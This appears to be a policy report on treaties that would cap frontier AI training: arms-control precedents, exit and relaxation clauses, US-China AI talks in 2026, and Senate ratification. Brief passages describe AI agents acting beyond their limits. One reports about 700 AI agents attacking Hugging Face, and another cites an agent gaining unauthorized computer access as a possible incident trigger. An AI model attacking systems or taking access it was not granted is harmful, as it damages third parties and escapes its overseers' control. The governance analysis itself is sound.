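| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | The ban itself | Possibly separate treaties for parts of it | 1 or more |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits above a computing threshold | A pause if the risk is unacceptable | 1 |
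| Villalobos and Maas | A broad convention with some firm limits | Listed protocols | 1, plus 1 for each protocol |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | A convention on aims and procedures | A safety protocol, then up to eight others | 2 for safety limits, up to 10 in all |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Technical exchange | Perhaps informal red lines | 0 |

### Whether arms control began small

Scher and colleagues justify their stages partly by arguing that arms control agreements have usually developed in stages. A stronger version of the claim is that states almost never begin with a comprehensive agreement.

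Several nuclear arms agreements followed a phased approach. Governments restricted nuclear tests in the atmosphere decades before they signed a ban on all nuclear tests, and the 1972 missile freeze came before any cuts. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, weeks before they concluded the partial test ban. Early attempts to settle everything at once failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under international control, and the Soviet Union refused.

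Other cases don't fit the claim. The INF Treaty eliminated a class of missiles that no earlier treaty had limited. The Biological Weapons Convention banned the possession of all biological weapons in one step. A defender of the claim could answer that the Geneva Protocol had already banned their use in 1925. But if any earlier agreement on a related subject counts as a first step, almost every treaty has one, and the claim has very little content.

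Even when small agreements came first, governments often had not planned it that way, as with the partial test ban and the INF Treaty. The order reflects what governments could agree on at the time and doesn't show that the first agreement made the second easier to ratify. The failures of START II, the comprehensive test ban and Kyoto suggest that it often didn't.

The precedent is also a problem for people who expect superintelligence soon, because the comprehensive test ban was signed 33 years after the partial one. If Scher and colleagues are right that monitoring becomes harder every year, a staged AI agreement would have to move much faster than the arms control they use as a model.

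### Fixed periods and conditions for ending a cap

Most phased proposals start with weak duties and add stronger ones. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) instead proposes a cap on training that would apply from the beginning, with governments deciding later how to loosen it. He takes the ozone convention as a partial model, although that convention postponed the limits.

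Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the cap when governments meet it, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. He reviewed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that specified when the problem would be solved and the treaty would end. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave.

He judged seven possible approaches by how accurately they track the danger, how easily governments could verify them, how much freedom they leave each country and whether they have a good precedent.

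| Approach | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No recent AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
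| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Agree on the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress on safety is the condition for lifting the cap that best reflects the danger, but it is hard to define in advance. Experts disagree about what would count as enough, and companies eager to resume training would have a strong incentive to satisfy the wording of a condition without fulfilling its purpose. A record free of incidents is easier to check, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause an incident.

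Finke therefore combines several approaches. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A country could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events.

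Finke writes about governments, but his design is directly relevant to the pivotal bloc of senators. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that these senators think there is a 40 percent chance that AI is dangerous enough to justify a cap. Each year of the cap is worth +1 to them if AI is that dangerous and -1 if it isn't, for an expected value of -0.2 a year. They would reject a 20-year treaty, which has an expected value of -4.

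Now suppose the treaty lasts five years and continues for another 15 only if research by then confirms the danger. The first five years are worth -1. The 40 percent chance of 15 useful years adds 6, so the treaty is worth +5 and the bloc votes yes.

Research may not give a clear answer in five years, so it matters whether the treaty then ends or continues by default. The bloc accepts a treaty that ends by default if the chance of a clear answer is above about 17 percent, but it accepts one that continues only if the chance is above about 44 percent. An automatic end reassures doubtful senators because they don't have to trust a future government to lift an unnecessary cap.

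That reassurance has a drawback for supporters of a cap, because under Finke's terms a single large country could end the restrictions by refusing every proposed condition and then refusing an extension. He also recognizes that developers who expect a fixed limit to lapse could spend its last years preparing to train much larger models. They would have little reason to adapt to the limit, just as workers have little reason to adapt to a temporary reform.

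The right to withdraw involves a similar trade-off. Finke chose a notice period of four months because the fastest construction of a major AI data center has taken about that long, so members could respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. Only about 28 percent of a sample of 86 international agreements had a notice period of four months or less. If no outside country could realistically catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which allowed no early exit. The treaty held for over a decade, but Japan gave notice in 1934 and the limits ended two years later.

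The MIRI draft makes leaving much harder. It has no end date and requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. After leaving, the country would still face sanctions, or even an attack, if it tried to build superintelligence. These terms would do little to reassure a senator who worries that the cap may be unnecessary.

But the same exit terms would bind China. A senator who mainly fears that China will sign, prepare and then leave might reject Finke's four-month exit period but accept MIRI's twelve-month one. Negotiators would need to know which fear is more common among the pivotal senators before choosing an exit clause, and a treaty that needs 67 votes may have to satisfy both groups.

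A fixed period could help with both fears if the extension required a new Senate vote. Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate, so under an ordinary exit clause senators would have to rely on the president both to keep a useful cap and to end a useless one. With a scheduled vote, they could at least decide whether to extend it. The drawback is that 34 senators could block the extension and end a cap that was working.

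## Prospects for ratifying an AI agreement after the 2026 US elections

Senators can't vote on creating or extending a cap on AI training until a president sends them a treaty. By December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had talked about AI on and off for two and a half years without announcing treaty negotiations. Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November, but President Trump stays in office until January 2029.

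### The talks so far

| Date | Occasion | What the two governments agreed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Talks in Geneva | To exchange views on AI risks |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | To begin new talks on AI |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | To hold a regular dialogue and set up an incident channel |
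| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Humans should take part in military decisions that use AI |

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, notes that the Lima statement was brief and non-binding. The Geneva talks did not survive the change of administration two months later. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing written before the September summit, attributes this mainly to staffing, because generalist diplomats and White House officials ran the talks without support from technical agencies. It adds that Beijing announced the May 2026 talks as a formal result of the earlier summit, while Washington at first issued no statement.

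At the September summit, the United States and China named their talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for all AI. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits and meet again by November. The fact sheet also announced the channel for incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other.

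Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, described a somewhat larger agenda on November 10. He expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A missile defense system that fires by itself might violate the first version but not the second.

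The understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, so there is no text to show which version is right. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua, as cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a more general account, in which Xi proposed working together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

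Neither country's legislature had to vote on any of these steps. The Case-Zablocki Act may require officials to report the incident channel to Congress if they put its terms in writing. The Shenzhen understanding was oral and apparently not binding, so they may never have to write it down. Senators therefore have no text to examine, and nobody knows yet how they would vote on a binding agreement.

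### What Trump and Xi say about limits

Trump has made inconsistent statements about limits on AI. Before the September summit, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Afterwards, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation." Soon after, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes," though not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value (Frudd, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, 2026).

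The statements are consistent if Trump would accept safety rules that put little burden on American companies. A training cap would burden the leading developers heavily and would mean giving up the race as he describes it, in which "whoever wins SI wins."

Xi has sounded more willing than Trump to cooperate on AI safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts Xi's call for joint work on security risks with Trump's speech in Shenzhen. But Xi's public remarks at the two summits were about human control of AI, which a government can support without giving up any training runs, so they don't show whether China would accept a cap on training.

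The form of the cap would be a problem for both leaders. Trump puts the American lead at one to two years. Freezing each country's AI at its current level would keep China behind, while the same limit for both could let China catch up. Senator Jackson raised a similar problem in 1972, when he objected to a freeze that left the Soviet Union with more missiles. This time the United States is ahead, so a freeze would please the Senate, but Beijing would find an equal limit easier to accept.

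### Who has to agree in China

If Xi wanted an AI treaty, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress would almost certainly approve it. It would be harder to get the ministries and the military to agree on terms and then carry them out.

Authority over AI in China is divided. The Cyberspace Administration registers generative AI services and checks their security. One ministry sets industrial policy and technical standards, another body plans data centers, and the security services and the military have their own interests. The Foreign Ministry represents China in AI talks, but Asia Society argues that it lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the other agencies. No Chinese agency both evaluates the most advanced models and has authority over them.

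The military may be the hardest to persuade. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than an enemy can. A strict rule on human involvement would slow those decisions. American commanders have similar reasons to prefer a loose rule. In September the defense secretary announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

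Chinese scientists have argued that a serious safety assessment requires access to the system being assessed. This is reasonable, but American officials can easily interpret it as a request for American technology. The United States also has no obvious partner for technical work, because China's closest counterpart to a national AI safety institute is a network of universities and laboratories rather than a government agency.

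These divisions would probably do more to delay a treaty than to threaten its ratification in China. They could still lose it votes in the US Senate, where opponents could argue that Chinese diplomats had promised something they had no power to deliver. Putnam calls that kind of failure involuntary defection. The Asia Society briefing expects the process to take at least one to two years and does not expect it to end in a single arms control treaty. It predicts a mixture of technical channels, political oversight and narrow measures on risks that both governments already recognize, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology.

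### Eleven Republicans

Democrats gained nine Senate seats and will hold a 56-44 majority from January, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). If all 100 senators vote and all 56 Democrats and their allies support a treaty, it will need 11 Republican votes, a quarter of the party's senators. In the outgoing Senate, it would have needed 20.

Earlier votes give some idea of how hard it would be to win 11 Republican votes. The last column shows how many Republicans out of 44 would vote in favor if the share were the same as for each earlier agreement.

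| Agreement | Republicans in support | Same share of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | 29 of 55 | 23 |
| Kigali Amendment (2022) | At least 19 of 50 | 17 |
| New START (2010) | 13 of 42 | 14 |
| Comprehensive test ban (1999) | 4 of 55 | 3 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 0 of 54 | 0 |

The first three would have passed in the new Senate. Industry lobbied for the chemical and Kigali agreements, and Obama offered side payments for New START. An AI treaty might get some help from industry too, since the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI said in September that developers should slow the pace of progress. But endorsing a slower pace is much easier than lobbying for a treaty with inspectors and a legal limit.

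The calculation also assumes that no Democrat votes against the treaty, and supporters would need another Republican vote for each one who did. Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, has pressed Trump to restrict China's access to American chips, and some Democrats might reject a treaty that relaxed those restrictions.

Which president submits the treaty could matter more than exactly how many seats each party holds. Kreps and colleagues argue that hawkish presidents have to give up less to win ratification because their signature reassures doubtful senators. Trump has called warnings of catastrophic AI risk a "HOAX," according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. If he nevertheless signed a cap, Republican senators would have good reason to think he had seen strong evidence for it, and opposing it would mean opposing the leader of their party. A Democratic president elected in 2028 would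 need the same votes from senators who might gain from the president's defeat. Trump would therefore probably have a better chance of getting a cap ratified, although he is less likely to propose one.

### What members of Congress have said

Seventeen Democratic senators wrote to Trump on September 23, the day before the Washington summit. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) describes the letter, which Chris Van Hollen of Maryland led. The senators asked for a formal agreement with China on how the two countries develop, test and use advanced AI, and for technical work on verifying it. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. They cited Cold War arms control as a precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on verification despite their differences.

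The letter does not guarantee 17 votes for ratification. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* uses the words "formal agreement," which could mean something other than a treaty. The senators also ran little risk of having to vote on an agreement, because they were addressing a president of the other party who, according to enikos.gr's *Politico*, had just told the United Nations that he would not stifle AI. However, senators who did not sign may still support limits.

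The clearest Republican comments came from the House, whose members have no vote on an Article II treaty. Brett Guthrie of Kentucky scoffed at the idea of limiting America and relying on China to respond. Speaker Mike Johnson warned that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China," according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. But the party is not united. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida called for a special session on AI.

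Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, are pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Hawley's example shows why support for domestic rules is a poor guide to support for a treaty. In January 2025 he introduced a bill to cut American ties with Chinese AI development. A senator who distrusts both the AI companies and Beijing might accept a cap with strict inspections, but could just as well decide that no inspection in China would be strict enough.

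The same problem affects opinion polls. A voter may want the government to regulate AI and still oppose a treaty that binds American companies while relying on a Chinese promise. A useful poll would describe that choice, for example by asking, "Should the United States stop training AI models above a certain size if China does the same and both countries admit inspectors?" Leaving out the inspectors, or mentioning that American companies are ahead, could change the answers considerably. In the Paris experiments, people's support depended on both the cost of a policy and what their government had already pledged.

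The November elections gave Republican senators little reason to conclude that voters are demanding a treaty with China. Democrats campaigned on a wide range of complaints, and HeadTopics' *Democratic sweep of competitive Senate elections caps off national rebuke of GOP* reports that Schumer's priorities are the cost of living and corruption.

### Using a law instead

Congress can also approve an agreement by passing a law, which looks much easier for a party with 56 senators.

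| Route | Votes needed in Congress | Republican senators needed |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 67 senators | 11 |
| Law that the president signs | 60 senators to end debate, and a majority of the House | 4 |
| Law that the president signs, if the Senate abolishes the filibuster | A majority of each chamber | 0 |
| Law passed over a veto | Two-thirds of each chamber | 11 |

The table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats vote yes. The filibuster lets 41 senators hold up a bill. A Senate majority can abolish it if it is willing to go without that protection when it is next in the minority.

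The two easier routes need a president who wants the agreement. To override a Trump veto, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and 290 House votes. KSL reports that Democrats had picked up 42 House seats by late November. If those are net gains on the 215 seats the party won in 2024, it will have about 257 and would need around 33 Republicans. The route through both houses is therefore easier than a treaty vote if the president supports the agreement and harder if he opposes it.

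Even a veto override would not produce an agreement. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court described negotiation as the president's power alone and added that the Senate can't conclude or ratify a treaty without him. Congress can state negotiating goals, demand reports and withhold money, but it can't send its own delegation to Beijing to sign a text. The president can also refuse to ratify a treaty that the Senate has already approved.

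Congress can limit American companies without an international agreement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar are pursuing the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit AI that humans can't control. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency set safety rules. Before the bill's text came out, Casar said the pause should come with an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China." Even if the final law directed the president to seek such a treaty, he would still decide whether to negotiate and what terms to accept.

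Casar argues that an American pause would make a treaty more likely because it would show China that the United States was serious. He adds that Chinese companies train their models partly on American ones, so a pause would slow those companies too. But China would get American restraint before committing to anything in return. In the data-center example, the pivotal senators had no reason to accept a cap once they had inspections, and the Chinese government might likewise see no reason to accept one once American companies had stopped.

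A conditional law could avoid this by making the American cap take effect only when China adopts an equal one. Someone would have to certify that China had done so. A president who opposed the cap could decline to certify or, if the law gave that job to an independent body, challenge the body's authority in court. The law would also need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto.

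### What senators could learn from the dialogue

The dialogue and the incident channel already exist, at least on paper, and could help or hurt a later treaty. They could help, for example, by giving doubtful senators evidence about China.

The incident channel depends on arrangements that neither country has completed. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country could trigger a notification. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed a higher threshold: serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

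Suppose senators think there is an even chance that China would comply with a training cap. Suppose also that China would report 80 percent of its serious incidents if it were going to comply, and 60 percent if it planned to cheat, since reporting would do it little harm. (The numbers are invented.) A report should then raise the senators' estimate that China would comply from 50 to only about 57 percent. Suppose instead that the governments arrange a trial inspection of a training run, which China would allow with a probability of 90 percent if it were going to comply and 30 percent if it planned to cheat. If inspectors get in, the estimate should rise from 50 to 75 percent.

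If no report arrives, senators will struggle to tell whether nothing happened, a Chinese company hid an incident from its own government, or Beijing knew of an incident and decided not to report it.

Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods might be more valuable, because a treaty that allows a pause when audits find danger requires both countries to agree on what counts as danger. But testers need to publish enough for senators to judge the results, and the United States has been disclosing less. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the government's greatest expertise in testing advanced models, and in June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The administration's new benchmark for cyber abilities is classified.

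Some of this secrecy is justified, because a public test can teach attackers what to attempt. Triolo also thinks the incident channel will last only if both countries can protect sensitive information. But the more they protect it, the less evidence reaches the people who would vote on a treaty. A compromise would be to brief the relevant committees in secret. This could inform a few influential senators and leave the rest to rely on them, as senators relied on Kyl and Corker over New START.

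### Whom a first step could satisfy

The 1963 test ban probably weakened the campaign against testing by ending fallout. The incident channel is less likely to have this effect, because it does not stop the events that alarm people. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and a channel to Beijing would not have prevented the attack. If officials announced incidents after reporting them, the channel might draw attention to the danger. The word "guardrails," which Trump has used for the Shenzhen understanding, is more likely to make voters complacent. Voters who hear that the two leaders have agreed on guardrails may assume that the agreement limits what companies can build.

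The channel also gives Republican senators little that they would otherwise accept a cap to get. A different first deal could do more to hurt the chances of a cap. Bessent calls Chinese AI models "dangerous" and blames them for AI-based cyberattacks. If, in return for lower tariffs, China agreed to stop releasing its most capable models for anyone to download, Republicans would get the part of an AI agreement they most want and have less reason to accept a cap on American companies. Supporters of a cap would lose one of their best bargaining tools, though the deal might still be worth making if it reduced cyberattacks.

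Companies and officials will gain a stake in the talks only if the talks require them to invest. A reporting law would lead AI companies to create compliance departments, and joint testing would give CAISI and its Chinese counterparts a reason to seek larger budgets, but an annual meeting would do neither. Senators have begun work on a bipartisan bill that would make companies test for and report catastrophic risks. Such a law could help the talks more than another summit would, as the 2020 law on refrigerants helped the Kigali Amendment.

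### What Congress could demand and a successor could undo

Congress can put conditions on the talks without voting on an agreement. Since 2011 it has used NASA's budget to restrict the agency's cooperation with China, and it could do the same to agencies that test AI. It could forbid them to share evaluation tools, or require the president to keep export controls on chips out of the negotiations. Schumer and many Republicans already favor tight chip controls, so a requirement to keep them out of the negotiations could attract support from both parties. The Commerce Department tightened the chip controls again three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

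A condition on chip exports would do harm if it led undecided senators to commit to permanent controls before they knew what China would offer. China might accept inspectors in exchange for better chips, and those senators might value that trade more than the controls. A resolution that the United States must keep its lead would be worse, because no cap that applied equally to both countries could satisfy it.

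The new Democratic majority could also introduce a resolution calling for a verified cap. Opponents could filibuster it, so supporters would need 60 votes to end debate, including at least four Republicans. Democratic committee chairs would not need any Republican votes to hold hearings on how verification would work. Hearings would be especially useful because they would show which Republicans object to limits in principle and which doubt that China would comply.

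The next president can drop anything Trump agrees to without Congress. The Geneva talks lasted only until January 2025. Better staffing might have saved them, as the Asia Society briefing implies, but a new president who wanted nothing from the talks could have ended them even if they had been well staffed. The current dialogue depends heavily on Bessent, whose department does not traditionally deal with AI. A law would last longer. In June Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat from Arizona, introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability in the American military's use of AI. If Congress passed them, American forces would remain bound by those rules even if a later president repudiated the Shenzhen understanding, but the rules would not bind China.

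### Two years at the current pace

The time between a first agreement and a second matters more for AI than it did for most of the historical cases. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a "time horizon", the length of task that a system completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Over two years, the horizon grows by a factor of 2 raised to the number of doublings, so the growth depends heavily on the doubling time.

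| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, trend since 2024 | 89 days | 8.2 | About 295 times |
| UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic | About 4 months | 6 | 64 times |
| METR, trend since 2019 | About 196 days | 3.7 | About 13 times |

METR published its estimates in *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026. The UK institute's figure, from *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), is for tasks that a system completes 80 percent of the time. Anthropic published its own figure in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026.

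If the length of task that AI systems can handle doubles every four months, it will grow from 16 hours today to 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work, in two years. Nobody has measured a capability close to that. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours because its tests contain too few long tasks, and the best systems had reached that level by spring 2026. The tests also consist mostly of software work with clear measures of success. A 64-fold increase in task length does not make a system 64 times as dangerous, and the pace could slow, particularly if companies extend the pauses some of them began this year.

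A two-year gap would be awkward even on the slowest estimate in the table. Negotiators would have to choose limits for systems far more capable than any they had tested. Senators would be judging a trial inspection of an earlier generation of AI. START II was similarly out of date before the Duma approved it.

Trump's term ends about 25 months after December 2026, which is enough time for six doublings of task length at the middle rate. If a government waits for his successor and then needs two years to negotiate and ratify a treaty, task length would double twelve times at that rate, increasing by a factor of 4,096. A delay that long is realistic, though the projected increase is too speculative to plan around.

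The delay is a strong argument against waiting for the dialogue to finish before starting treaty talks. A comprehensive treaty is still out of reach for now, since Trump has shown no interest in negotiating one. Meanwhile, officials and researchers could test inspections on real training runs, draft a treaty text and work out how members would adjust a cap as the technology changes. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could agree to a first trial inspection without asking either legislature for approval.
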